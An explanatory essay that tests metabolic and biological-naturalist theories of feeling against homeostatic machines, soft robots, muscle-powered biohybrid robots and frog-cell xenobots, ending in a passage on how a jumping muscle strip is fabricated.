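# Muscle-driven robots and frog-cell organisms as tests of metabolic views of feeling

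## Feelings, metabolism and machines with living parts

Metabolic views of feeling, found in philosophy and neuroscience, hold that only a living thing, one that keeps itself in existence through its own chemistry, can feel pain, hunger or ease. For most of the history of robotics, these views implied that no robot felt anything, because robots were made of metal, plastic and silicon, none of which was alive. But engineers and biologists now build machines that contain living cells, including some made entirely of them.

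One machine with living parts is a strip of gel that swims. Chu (2026), in *Powered by muscle cells, a paper-thin robot swims through watery maze*, reported from MIT that its skeleton is a film about the length and width of a stick of gum. A layer of living muscle cells, much thinner than a hair, covers each half. The engineers genetically altered the cells to twitch under light, so a flash on one half makes that half flap like a fin. They steer the strip through a simple maze at up to four body lengths a minute by choosing which fin to light and when. The strip will also follow a light in a researcher's hand, according to Kardoudi (2026), in *MIT robot swims through water via living muscle cells*.

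The other is the xenobot, a body about a millimetre across or less, built from embryonic cells of the clawed frog *Xenopus laevis*, with no gel or plastic. Some xenobots swim by beating the tiny hairs on their surface. The biologist Douglas Blackiston and colleagues cut about halfway through xenobots with a scalpel, and none of them died. According to the review *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, nearby cells moved towards the wound, and within 15 minutes it had closed and the body had regained its shape.

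The strip can tear and its cells can starve, and a scalpel can cut open the xenobot. It takes an argument to show that such damage is bad for the strip or the xenobot itself, as a burn is bad for a kitten, because damage to an object may be bad only for someone else, as rust on a car is bad for its owner. It takes a further argument to show that either of them could feel the damage.

### Affect, intelligence and responsiveness

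Affect means felt states that are good or bad for the one who has them, such as pain, hunger or ease. Valence is whether a felt state is good or bad. A toothache has negative valence, and warmth after cold has positive valence. A low reading on a fuel gauge is not affect, because nobody feels it. Looking at a grey wall is a conscious experience, but it may not be affect, because there may be nothing good or bad about it.

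Intelligence is distinct from consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do, quoting a standard definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". For consciousness he uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's test, that there is something it is like to be the creature. In principle, a system could pass every test of ability without being conscious, and a creature with almost no ability could feel pain. The gel strip's lack of intelligence is therefore no evidence either way about whether it feels.

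Responsiveness is easy to mistake for feeling, partly because the word "sentience" is used for both. Seth avoids the word, pointing out that some researchers use it for mere sensitivity to a stimulus and others for conscious experience that feels good or bad. The strip's muscle cells respond to light, but so does photographic film. When the strip follows a hand-held lamp, it looks much like an animal pursuing something it wants, but no one has reason to believe that the strip, rather than the person holding the lamp, wants anything.

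### Homeostasis without life

One reason to connect feeling with metabolism is that many feelings go with the state of the body. Hunger, thirst, chill and breathlessness each accompany some quantity that an animal has to keep within limits. Keeping such quantities within their limits is called homeostasis, and Ashby (1952) gave an unusually exact account of it in *Design for a Brain*.

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. His opening example of how the body keeps what Ashby called an "essential variable" within limits was blood sugar. The tissues starve if it falls below about 0.06 per cent, and other harm follows if it rises above about 0.18 per cent. If the level drops under about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose,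 and appetite rises. If the level climbs too far, the pancreas releases more insulin, the liver, muscles and skin take sugar out of the blood, and the kidneys pass some into the urine. In each case, something pushes the variable towards its limit, and the start of the change sets off a mechanism that opposes it.

Ashby thought the same pattern covered learned behaviour. A kitten meeting its first fire may walk into it or try to stalk it. An experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves as the fire changes. Ashby also listed appetite and thirst among the mechanisms involved, alongside insulin and sweat. Seth makes a similar connection, starting from experience. He argues that vision is mostly about what is there, whereas emotion is mostly about things being good or bad, as one would expect of a process that regulates a body.

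But homeostasis does not require a body of that sort. Ashby demonstrated this with the Homeostat, a machine he finished in 1948. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet on top and sent the other three units a current proportional to how far its magnet had swung from the centre, so every magnet pushed on every other. Depending on how the connections were set, the magnets either settled at the centre and returned there after a nudge, or swung away faster and faster.

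Ashby added a way out of the bad settings. When a magnet swung past about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a rotary switch moved to the next of its 25 positions, each of which gave that unit's connections new values taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept moving until the magnets stayed within their limits. Four such switches gave 390,625 combinations. When Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the machine stepped through new wirings until it was stable again. It also reached a stable wiring after he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built it.

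Ashby compared the Homeostat with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the ailerons backwards, an ordinary autopilot will increase any small roll until the plane crashes. An autopilot built on the Homeostat's principle would increase the roll only until the tilt triggered a rewiring.

At about the same time, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter was building small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, listed their working parts as two receptors, two "nerve cells" (valve amplifiers) and two effectors. Moderate light drew a tortoise forward and bright light turned it aside. With a full battery, it swerved away from the bright lamp in its recharging hutch. As the charge fell, the threshold for "too bright" shifted and the hutch became attractive. One tortoise would move about near the hutch until its battery ran low and then go in, according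 to *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, a short note from Carnegie Mellon University.

A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its dock does much the same today. Machines like this are silicon homeostats: non-living machines that hold chosen variables, such as battery charge or temperature, within set limits. (Walter's had valves where a modern one has chips, which makes no difference to the argument.)

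Critics think that nothing matters to such a machine, and the details above suggest why. The Homeostat held its magnets near the centre, but it came to no harm if they strayed. Ashby set the limit at 45 degrees and could have set it at 30, whereas nobody chose the temperature at which a kitten's skin burns. The machines can also be switched off without damage. The Homeostat is unchanged when its power is cut, and a robot tortoise left with a flat battery for a year will run again once recharged, but an animal that stops regulating itself soon dies.

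According to this criticism, the machines lack stakes, meaning something a system can lose that matters to the system itself, above all its continued existence. Seth says living things have "skin in the game". He grants that a robot that needs energy and an intact body could have real, non-biological homeostasis, but he denies that it would have autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system continually makes its own components and boundary, as a cell does but a car factory does not.

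The tortoises also show that a simple circuit can produce behaviour that looks self-aware. In front of a mirror, a tortoise flickered and jigged, and in 1950 Walter wrote that such behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness", as Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* recounts. His own wiring notes give a simpler explanation. Light on the photocell switched off the tortoise's pilot lamp. The mirror reflected the lamp's light onto the photocell, which switched the lamp off. With the light gone, the circuit switched the lamp on again, and the cycle repeated.

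### The metabolic view

In its simplest form, the metabolic view of affect is that only a system that maintains itself through metabolism can have affect. Metabolism is all the chemical reactions by which a living thing takes in matter and energy and uses them to function and rebuild itself.

The argument is roughly that affect is good or bad *for* someone, and nothing can be good or bad for a system that has nothing to lose. A stone or a parked car goes on existing without doing anything, so it has no need to protect its existence. A metabolizing thing exists only as long as it keeps working to stay in existence. Seth quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas's line that for an organism "to be going is its very existence". A metabolizing thing therefore has something to lose, and proponents of the view add that nothing else does.

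The argument depends mostly on that last addition, which many philosophers reject. Computational functionalists hold that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. On their view, a silicon machine could in principle feel, just as a mammal does. Seth replies that simulating a thing does not in general produce it. Nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts rain, and a simulated stomach digests no food. But computers do play chess, and a sceptic will ask why pain should be more like digestion than like chess. Seth's reasons mostly concern how closely a brain's activity is tied to what its cells do to stay alive, but he concedes that his case is "not watertight".

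Seth's own position is biological naturalism, the view that only living systems, though not necessarily all of them, are conscious. (John Searle coined the name for a somewhat different doctrine.) Since affect is felt, biological naturalism implies that only living things have affect. The metabolic view of affect does not imply biological naturalism, because someone who holds the metabolic view could still accept that a silicon machine might have neutral experience, in which nothing felt good or bad.

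Biopsychism is the claim that life is sufficient for consciousness, so that every living system, including bacteria, is conscious or sentient. People often confuse it with biological naturalism, which claims that life is necessary for consciousness. Seth explicitly declines to endorse biopsychism and leaves open what separates the living things that are conscious from those that are not.

If someone could establish that a xenobot is fully alive and feels nothing, biopsychism would be false. Biological naturalism and the metabolic view would be unaffected, because neither implies that every living thing feels. Refuting them would require something that feels but is not alive. The same logic limits how far living machines can support the case for machine feeling. Showing that a xenobot metabolizes removes one reason for denying that it feels, but does not prove that it does.

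### What the cells run on

The cells in both kinds of machine power almost all their work with adenosine triphosphate (ATP), a small molecule that releases usable energy when it loses one of its phosphate groups. Cells hold very little ATP and constantly remake it using energy from food such as sugar and fat, mostly with the help of oxygen. A cell that stops making ATP soon loses control of what crosses its membrane and dies.

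Muscle uses ATP to produce movement. An electrical change at the cell's surface releases calcium inside the cell, which lets filaments of the protein myosin grip and pull filaments of another protein, actin. Each pull uses one molecule of ATP. Myosin needs a fresh molecule before it can let go, which is why dead bodies stiffen. Skeletal muscle, which moves the limbs, normally contracts only when a nerve signals it. Heart muscle cells beat on their own, and the first xenobots used them to move.

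The swimming xenobots move using cilia, which are tiny hairs on their cells. Motor proteins inside each hair bend it back and forth, again using ATP, and many hairs beating together push water along. This beating sweeps fluid over the skin of a frog embryo, but when the same cells form a free-floating ball, it moves the ball through the water.

Biologists take the frog cells from embryos only hours old, while they are still stem cells that can become skin, muscle or other tissue. A frog's egg is full of yolk, a store of fat and protein, and each cell gets a share as the egg divides. *Biological Robots*, an overview of the field, notes that xenobots can therefore live in fresh water without food, whereas robots built from mammal cells would need a special medium with nutrients and growth factors, and carefully set levels of carbon dioxide. Muscle robots have similar needs. Robohub's *Biohybrid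 robots built from living tissue start to take shape* (2016) described devices of rat or chicken muscle that had to stay near body temperature and depended on people to supply nutrient liquid regularly.

### Why the living machines are hard cases

The old argument about robots assumed that machines are not alive, and hardly anyone had to defend that assumption. The makers of xenobots deliberately combined the two. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, called them "completely biological machines". A computer designed them in simulation, and the team built the best designs out of living tissue. Whether to call them robots or organisms is partly a question of naming, but either way critics cannot dismiss them as "only silicon", because they contain none.

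Seth rightly observes that people have so far modified cells and not made them from scratch, so even synthetic biology falls short of a self-producing system of wholly human design. A critic might object that these machines are therefore alive only because their cells came from existing organisms. This doesn't seem to count against xenobots, because the metabolic view is about what a system does to stay in existence, and a xenobot's cells do that whoever put them together.

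Muscle-driven robots and frog-cell organisms pose different problems for metabolic views of feeling. In the gel strip, the muscle cells are alive and the gel is not, so it is unclear whether the *robot* metabolizes or merely has parts that do. Its control has traditionally come from outside too. The devices in the 2016 Robohub account had no onboard controller, and engineers drove them with electric fields or light. That is changing. Thompson (2026), in *Walking biohybrid robots combine embedded electronics with organic muscles*, reported on lab-grown muscle threaded with conductive fibres that carry nerve-like pulses in and sensory signals out.

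A xenobot is made entirely of living material, but in its usual form it has no nervous system. *Wetware network-based AI* (2026) emphasizes that it moves and repairs itself through the ordinary activity of its tissue, not through a designed control system. Seth discusses xenobots as evidence of how much living material can do, and adds that they have no direct connection to consciousness yet.

In an animal, metabolism occurs together with nerves, a whole body to maintain and a long evolutionary history of maintaining it, so it is difficult to tell which of these feeling depends on. The living machines have some of these features without the others, so the phrase "keeps itself in being through metabolism" is too vague to judge them by. It covers at least five separate requirements, from constant replacement of the system's own material to a sense of its own condition that guides the behavior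 of the whole system.

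## What metabolic views of affect demand of a system

The five requirements are material turnover, closure, precariousness, adaptivity and interoception. They come from work on different problems. Hans Jonas wanted to know what makes an organism an individual, the biologists who coined "autopoiesis" wanted to define life, and Seth wants to explain conscious experience. The requirements need to be treated separately because a machine may meet some and fail others. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, de Weerd points out that many of the properties biological naturalists appeal to, including autopoiesis and metabolism, do not obviously require a system to be alive.

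### Jonas on metabolism and concern

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas asked what makes an organism the same organism over time. A stone stays the same stone because it consists of the same matter, but an organism keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings, so its identity must depend on something else. Jonas argued that an organism persists as a form, a way of organising matter, which lasts only because the organism keeps building it out of new material.

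The condition of material turnover requires a system to last by continually exchanging and rebuilding its own material. Taking in fuel is not enough. Jonas observed that fuel passes through an engine and leaves it as it was, whereas food becomes part of the animal that eats it. Not all of the material has to turn over (proteins at the centre of the human eye's lens last a lifetime), but the parts that keep the system alive must.

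An organism cannot pause this metabolic work, and Jonas inferred that its own existence matters to it. He called this "concern", a word he took from Heidegger, who had applied it only to humans. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, explain that concern in this tradition need not involve conscious awareness. But Jonas did think it had an inner side, however faint, writing that "there is no organism without teleology; there is no teleology without inwardness", where teleology means the pursuit of ends. For Jonas, then, metabolism is both necessary and sufficient for a minimal inner life. He linked emotion more narrowly to animals. A plant's roots sit in its food supply, but an animal has to travel to its food, and Jonas thought desire kept it going until it arrived.

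The French philosopher Renaud Barbaras objected that Jonas read his own inner life into chemistry, since nothing in the outward facts of metabolism justifies inferring an inner life. Hverven and Netland reply that Jonas agreed about the outward facts. Jonas imagined a god who was a pure mathematician and knew the world only as matter in motion. This god could follow every particle in a cell and still miss that the cell was an individual with a centre of its own. According to Jonas, people notice this because they are living bodies themselves: "life can be known only by life".

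Jonas gave two supporting arguments. First, anyone who tries to convince others that purposes are unreal is pursuing a purpose, so at least humans have them. Second, since humans evolved from other organisms, it would be strange if purpose had begun with humans. The evolutionary argument makes it plausible that purpose emerged gradually, but it does not show that all organisms have it. Hearts also evolved gradually, and bacteria have none. The appeal to recognition seems weaker still for machines, because people who see striving in a bacterium may also see it in one of Walter's tortoises. Hverven and Netland also criticize Jonas for grading other organisms by how much they resemble humans, which leaves little room for purposes unlike human ones.

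Material turnover is also too easy a requirement to meet. A candle flame keeps its shape while wax vapour and oxygen stream through it, and a tornado does the same with air. Few people think a flame has anything to lose, so a defender of Jonas needs to say what an organism does with the matter passing through it that a flame does not.

### Self-production and closure

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave one answer in the early 1970s with the idea of autopoiesis. In a 1974 paper with Ricardo Uribe, they illustrated it with a computer model. Three kinds of particle move on a grid: a catalyst, a plentiful raw material and "links". The catalyst turns pairs of raw particles into links. Links join into chains, and a chain can close into a ring around the catalyst. Raw material can pass through the ring, but links and the catalyst cannot.

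Occasionally a link in the ring decays and leaves a gap. The catalyst keeps making links, and the ring stops them from escaping, so there is usually a loose one nearby to fill the gap. The catalyst thus maintains the ring that holds it and its products together. A cell does something similar with its membrane and enzymes, on a vastly greater scale.

Maturana and Varela did not offer autopoiesis as a theory of feeling. Their original account explicitly avoided purpose, as Hverven and Netland note. Varela later changed his mind, and his 2002 paper with the philosopher Andreas Weber combined autopoiesis with Jonas's idea of concern. The paper became central to enactivism, a school of cognitive science that explains minds through the activity of living bodies.

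"Makes its own components" is still a loose phrase, because no organism makes everything it depends on. Animals do not make oxygen. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, offered a more exact version by separating the material that flows through an organism from the structures that direct the flow. They called those structures constraints. A structure C constrains a process over a period τ if it meets two tests:

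1. The process would go differently without C.
2. C itself stays the same, in the respects that matter, over the period τ.

Blood vessels, for example, constrain where blood goes. Their walls hardly change in the minute or so that blood takes to go round the body, but over months they wear and need rebuilding. One constraint depends on another when the second directs the process that builds or repairs the first. That process normally takes much longer than τ.

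A set of constraints has closure if every member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. Montévil and Mossio write that such constraints "both depend on and contribute to maintaining each other". The heart and the blood vessels meet this condition. The vessels guide the oxygen and nutrients that the heart needs to rebuild its muscle, and the heart pumps the oxygen and nutrients that the vessels need to rebuild their walls.

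Montévil and Mossio insist that organisms combine closure in this sense with thermodynamic openness, meaning that matter and energy keep flowing in and out. A patient on a drip therefore does not lose closure by being unable to find food. Relying on someone else to replace a worn part is different, because the part, unlike food, is a constraint.

The definition also separates an organism from a candle. The flame melts the wax that feeds it but does not build the wick. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) call it controversial whether flames and similar systems have some simpler form of self-determination, and they think closure outside biology "appears to be highly unlikely". They do allow that an ecosystem might have closure. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to explain feeling by closure alone, since hardly anyone thinks that a forest, as opposed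 to the animals in it, can be in pain. Mossio and Bich themselves have the more modest aim of using closure to explain how organisms can have purposes and how a heart can work well or badly.

### Precariousness and adaptivity

Ashby's essential variables supply the notation for the next two conditions. Let *x* stand for the values of all the variables that a system has to keep within limits, and *V* for the viable region, the set of values at which it survives. For blood sugar taken alone, *V* is the range between Ashby's two limits. How *x* changes depends on its present value, on the system's own activity *a*, and on the surroundings *e*:

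d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *a*, *e*)

A system is precarious if *x* leaves *V* once *a* stops, even though the surroundings stay normal. A mammal leaves *V* within minutes if it stops breathing, whereas a stone has no activity to stop. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) give a related definition, in which a network of processes is precarious if each process runs down without the support of the others. Defining precariousness this way makes Jonas's remark that an organism has to keep going testable, because an experimenter can stop the activity and see whether *x* leaves *V*.

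Precariousness gives a system something to lose, but it does not by itself make one living state better than another. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis has the same gap, because self-production gives only an all-or-nothing norm. As long as a system is producing itself, any state is as good as any other by that norm. An animal is alive whether it is tired, ill, mildly hungry or starving, so the norm cannot explain why starving is worse than mild hunger.

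When a gap opens in the 1974 model's ring, a link may drift in and close it, but the model works in exactly the same way whether the ring is whole or about to break up. It can withstand some damage, but beyond a certain point it falls apart. Di Paolo concluded that a system can produce itself without anything being better or worse *from its own point of view*, and that for this it needs a further capacity, adaptivity.

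Let *h*(*x*) be the safety margin, the distance from *x* to the nearest edge of *V*. It is positive inside *V* and zero at the edge. The all-or-nothing norm depends only on whether *h* is above zero. An adaptive system also responds to how *h* is changing. When *h* is small and shrinking (d*h*/d*t* < 0), the system changes its activity so that *h* stops shrinking or begins to grow. It has to distinguish drift towards the edge from drift away from it, and respond differently to each. A marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push is not adaptive in this sense, because its workings don't change when it nears the rim.

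Enactivists often use the example of a bacterium swimming in sugar. It swims straight while the sugar concentration rises and tumbles into a new direction when it falls. This counts as adaptivity if the switch depends on how the cell's metabolism is doing, because the bacterium is then responding to its own margin of survival. If its receptors respond to sugar whether or not the cell needs it, the bacterium is merely following a rule that tends to keep it alive. Seth cites research suggesting that this swimming behaviour may be inseparable from metabolism, which would favour calling it adaptive.

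The philosophers Barandiaran and Moreno agree that a basic metabolism can set norms for a system, but they argue that adaptivity also requires a regulatory subsystem. This subsystem must be able to vary partly independently of the chemistry it regulates while still belonging to the whole. Similarly, a thermostat is useful because it is partly separate from the fire it controls. They also argue that movement-based behaviour can keep becoming more complex only if a nervous system appears.

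Enactivists say that a system with self-production and adaptivity engages in "sense-making", meaning that it deals with its surroundings as good or bad for itself. This sounds much like valence, but a system could sort things into good and bad without feeling anything. Barrett also argues that the nature of the value involved remained ambiguous even after enactivists added adaptivity and agency to the theory. The only norm in the original theory was a prohibition on whatever would destroy the system. It is unclear how much adaptivity adds to this. It could give the organism positive aims of its own, or only let it detect earlier that it is approaching conditions that would destroy it.

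### Seth's route from prediction to metabolism

Jonas and the enactivists begin with life and work towards mind. Seth's argument mostly goes the other way, starting from human experience. It relies on predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain guesses what is causing its sensory signals, compares the signals it predicted with those it received, and corrects the guess.

Seth applies this to interoception, the sensing of the body's own condition. Signals from the heart, gut and blood are as ambiguous as signals from the eyes, so the brain has to guess at their causes too. He proposes that emotions and moods depend on these guesses. Unlike visual guesses, they serve to regulate the body. Suppose the brain predicts a signal μ but receives *s*. It can remove the error, *s* − μ, by changing μ to fit *s*, as when someone realises that the shape in the hall is a coat. Or it can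 hold μ fixed and act until *s* fits it. If μ is the signal expected at normal body temperature and *s* comes from a chilled body, shivering and fetching a jumper both reduce the error. The prediction then works as a set point, and acting to reduce the error regulates the body.

Seth contrasts vision with emotion because a guess used to find out what is there should differ in character from a guess used to keep something under control. He thinks the best evidence that life and consciousness belong together comes from links like this one, where a fact about living bodies explains a fact about experience.

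A robot could do everything described so far. It could predict its battery voltage, treat the prediction as a set point and act to remove the error. To exclude robots, Seth has to show that regulation in animals is inseparable from the living material that carries it out. He argues that each neuron, like the whole body, has to keep itself alive. He cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which proposes that some of the electrical spikes neurons fire protect them from a build-up of damaging forms of oxygen. If so, the same spike both carries a signal in the brain and helps maintain the cell. Seth concludes that there is no sharp division between what a brain does and what it is made of, and that the self-regulation behind feeling extends down to autopoiesis.

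He supports this with the free energy principle, a mathematical account of self-maintaining systems developed chiefly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. A living thing has to stay within a narrow range of states, because, as Seth puts it, there are "many more ways of being mush". It therefore has to avoid sensory signals that would be very improbable for the kind of thing it is, such as those of a fish on dry land. The improbability of a signal *s* is −ln *p*(*s*), which is large when *p*(*s*) is small. An organism cannot calculate this directly, since it would have to consider every possible cause of the signal. But it can work with a quantity called variational free energy:

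*F* = *D* − ln *p*(*s*)

Here *D* measures how far the organism's current guess about the causes of *s* is from the best possible guess. *D* is never negative, so *F* is never smaller than −ln *p*(*s*), and an organism that keeps *F* low also keeps improbable signals rare. It can lower *F* by improving its guess, which reduces *D* (recognising the coat), or by acting to get a more probable signal (fetching the jumper).

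Metabolism also involves free energy, in the older physical sense of energy available to do work. Seth suggests that reducing free energy in metabolism and reducing it in perception may be, in some physical sense, the same process. If they are, then perceiving and feeling are continuous with staying alive, and a machine that only calculates *F* lacks something. He acknowledges continuing debate over what the equivalence amounts to and over the principle's larger claims. The equivalence is important because variational free energy on its own is just a function of signals and guesses, which a silicon chip can minimise.

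Seth distinguishes a weaker and a stronger conclusion. The weaker is that people can understand human consciousness only in light of their nature as living things, which might be true even if a robot could be conscious in some other way. The stronger is that consciousness depends on living material, so conscious AI would have to be "living" AI. Seth favours the stronger conclusion, but allows that life not based on carbon might qualify.

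### Who requires which condition

The last condition, interoception, comes from Seth's argument. It requires that the system sense its own state in a way that guides what the whole system does. Adaptivity does not require this effect on the whole system. A liver cell that corrects its own acidity is acting against a drift towards breakdown, but this may not affect the rest of the animal, whereas thirst changes what the whole animal does.

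The table shows that the authors use the conditions for different purposes. "Implied" means that a condition follows from the account but the author does not treat it as a separate requirement.

| Author | Material turnover | Closure | Precariousness | Adaptivity | Interoception | What the conditions are for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | Required | Implied | Required | Not separated out | Not required | Necessary and sufficient for a minimal inner life |
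| Maturana and Varela | Implied | Required, as self-production | Implied | Not required | Not required | A definition of life |
| Montévil and Mossio | Implied | Required | Implied | Not required | Not required | Necessary for biological organisation |
| Di Paolo | Implied | Required, as self-production | Required in his later work with Thompson | Required | Not required | Necessary and jointly sufficient for sense-making |
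| Seth | Required | Required, as autopoiesis | Implied | Implied | Central to emotion, but not a strict requirement for all consciousness | Necessary for consciousness, not sufficient |

No row in the table includes a claim that the five conditions together are sufficient for affect. Jonas comes closest, and he would have attributed some inwardness to every cell. The biochemist Nick Lane similarly now looks for a physical basis of feeling in bacteria. Seth does not go that far. He suggests that some living things may not need to combine signals from the body and the world to survive, which would be one way for life to exist without consciousness.

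The strictest metabolic view of affect would treat all five as necessary, and there is a reasonable case for this. Turnover and closure are supposed to make the system a self that exists through its own activity, rather than an assembled object. Precariousness means that this self can be lost. Adaptivity allows things to go better or worse for it by degrees, as in hunger. Interoception makes these changes affect the whole system, which matters because the whole animal feels hungry, not its liver.

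### Scoring a robot that charges itself

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner needs more than 5 per cent charge to work and uses one percentage point a minute while cleaning. At 15 per cent, its program sends it back to a dock three minutes away.

The robot does well on adaptivity, at least by the formula. If *V* is the range of battery charge above 5 per cent, then at 15 per cent the margin *h* is ten points, and at the present rate the robot has ten minutes left. It changes course and docks at 12 per cent, and *h* begins to rise. The robot also meets the minimal definition of interoception, since a reading from inside the machine redirects all its behaviour.

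The robot fails the requirement of material turnover. Charging moves lithium ions from one side of the battery to the other but adds no matter to the robot. Its wheels and brushes wear down, and nothing in the robot replaces them.

The robot fails the test of closure because its battery and charge controller do not maintain each other. On Montévil and Mossio's definition, one constraint depends on another only if the other helps to build or repair it. The controller arguably helps to preserve the battery by preventing overcharging, but the battery only powers the controller and does nothing to repair it. When the controller wears out, the owner has to buy another.

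Whether the robot counts as precarious under the formula depends on how one defines *V*. *V* has to be the region in which the system continues to exist, not the region in which it remains useful to somebody. A robot that has sat on a shelf with a flat battery for ten years is still in *V*, so the robot fails this condition too. If *V* instead meant "above 5 per cent charge", the robot would count as precarious, because its battery slowly loses charge even when it is switched off. But a robot that has lost its charge hasn't fallen apart, and its owner can recharge it or fit a new battery. Switching it off even *slows* the loss, since cleaning drains the battery, whereas an animal's own activity holds it together.

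Redrawing *V* also makes the robot fail on adaptivity, because the 5 per cent limit it steers away from is not the point at which it would stop existing. Its interoception is also weak, because the charge it senses is not the condition of a body that it is keeping in existence. With *V* drawn at 5 per cent charge, the robot passes on precariousness, adaptivity and interoception, and fails on material turnover and closure. If the criteria are read as a strict metabolic theorist would read them, it fails all five.

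This result fits Seth's concession that robots could have real homeostasis, though not autopoiesis. He concedes that they could also have allostasis, which means keeping a system stable by adjusting it before a problem occurs (blood pressure rises briefly as people stand up, so that they do not faint). He can concede both because he thinks the important difference between robots and living things is autopoiesis.

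A robot with a frame of ice, kept frozen by its own solar-powered freezer, could do better. If the freezer stopped, the frame would melt and the robot would be destroyed. Its existence is therefore precarious, and the temperature it must stay below is set by the melting point of its frame rather than picked by a designer. Few people would conclude that the robot minds melting. A metabolic theorist can explain this by pointing out that the robot never rebuilds its freezer or solar panel, so it has neither turnover nor closure. A sceptic may suspect that the theorist had already decided the robot felt nothing and then looked for a reason.

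### Soft robots that can come to harm

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose building robots that have something at stake. They start from the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals they are. A chess program's goals belong to its programmers. Man and Damasio want an intelligent machine to have self-preservation as the goal behind its other goals, as living things do. Damasio has long argued that feelings are the mental expression of how well life is going in the body, so he sees a machine that regulates its own condition as a natural place to look for something like feelings.

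Man and Damasio would start "by, paradoxically, introducing vulnerability", as Nerdist quotes them, whereas engineers usually make robots tougher. They would use soft robotics, which replaces rigid metal with stretchy materials. They cite research on an electronic skin that detects and locates damage at several places at once, and on soft materials that heal after a cut. A soft body full of sensors can be slightly stretched, badly stretched, punctured or half healed, while a rigid robot arm tends to be either working or broken. This range of states gives the soft body something much closer to the graded margin *h* than a single battery reading does.

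The other ingredient is what Man and Damasio call multisensory abstraction, in which a machine learns patterns that hold across several senses. A robot that has cut itself on a sharp edge could learn to associate the sight of the edge with the damage signals from its skin, and avoid such edges in future. Man and Damasio predict that such robots would cope better in varied environments and would show "equivalents to feeling". Their conclusion, quoted by Nerdist, describes robots "acting as if they have feeling" and allows that the machines might never have full inner experience in the human sense.

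A stricter metabolic theorist will distinguish vulnerability from precariousness. A wine glass is vulnerable because a knock can break it, but it is not precarious, because it can sit in a cupboard for a century without doing anything. Likewise, a soft robot will still be there next year if someone switches it off and puts it in a drawer. The interviewee in Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* draws a similar contrast between robots, which someone can disconnect or take an axe to, and humans, who have "a different kind of vulnerability", with a birth, growth, decline and death. On material turnover, the soft robot does no better than the vacuum cleaner. On closure it does slightly better, since a self-healing skin repairs itself, but the robot does not make the skin's polymer or the motors and chips underneath.

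Man and Damasio could reply that they claim only that a process *resembling* homeostasis might give the robot a source of motivation, not that the robot is alive. It would also be unfair to dismiss the robot's goals merely because engineers put them there, since kittens did not choose their evolved dislike of being burned either.

I think the strict theorist's best reply is that an engineer could reprogram the soft robot to seek out punctures, and its body would be no worse off between them. But changing what a kitten wants would not make burning harmless to it, because its tissue would still die.

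That reply shows that the kitten's limits belong to its body in a way that the robot's goals do not. It doesn't show that only such limits can matter to a system, a claim Man and Damasio would deny. But it suggests that engineers could avoid the difficulty by building a machine with a material that dies if its own chemistry stops. Living muscle is such a material, and engineers have been attaching it to robots for years.

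## How robots driven by living muscle work

Biohybrid robots combine living cells or tissue with artificial parts. In 2004 the engineers Hugh Herr and Robert Dennis built an early one by attaching muscles cut from frogs to a flexible skeleton and stimulating them with electricity. It swam like a tadpole, at up to a third of its own length per second. In her review *Biofabrication of Living Actuators* (2024), Ritu Raman, whose MIT laboratory built the gel swimmer, considers animals a poor long-term source of muscle because each robot requires a dead animal and muscles vary from animal to animal. Most engineers in the field now grow muscle from cells.

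### From loose cells to a jumping robot

Lab-grown muscle often contracts so slightly that the movement is barely visible (ETH Zurich, *One small leap for a muscle, one giant step for robotics*, 2026). In *Co-optimized volumetric muscle design for large dynamic deformations in versatile biohybrid robots* (2026), Balciunaite, Michelis and colleagues tried to get more movement from the same amount of muscle by designing the muscle and its skeleton together. One result was a soft strip, 15 mm long and 3.5 mm wide, that jumps.

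The team first simulated a thin slab on a computer, dividing it into small blocks that could each be muscle or plain gel. An evolutionary algorithm tried 20 arrangements at a time, kept those that changed shape the most, and altered them at random to produce the next 20. After about 400 rounds, it produced a design with two layers, with muscle on one side and gel on the other. This design bends because the muscle shortens and the gel does not, much as the strip in an old thermostat curls because its two metals expand by different amounts when the temperature changes. Further simulations showed that the muscle should make up 40 to 50 per cent of the thickness if the two layers were equally stiff.

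To build the strip, the team first spent about a minute printing the gel skeleton, with grooves 0.3 mm wide along the top. They dried it for four hours, partly under ultraviolet light to kill microbes. Then they added a drop of a second gel containing a few hundred thousand mouse cells. They set the drop with half a minute of light and half an hour at body temperature.

The cells were myoblasts, the immature cells from which muscle forms, and came from C2C12, a mouse cell line that can divide indefinitely. A laboratory therefore needs no new animals for the muscle cells, but the gel around them still depends on mice, because about two thirds of it is Matrigel, a material extracted from mouse tumours. The myoblasts multiplied for the first few days. On the third day, the team moved them to a liquid that prompts them to mature, and they began to fuse into long fibres with many nuclei each.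 The whole process took two weeks, and by the end about three quarters of the nuclei were in mature fibres. The grooves lined up the fibres so that they pulled in the same direction.

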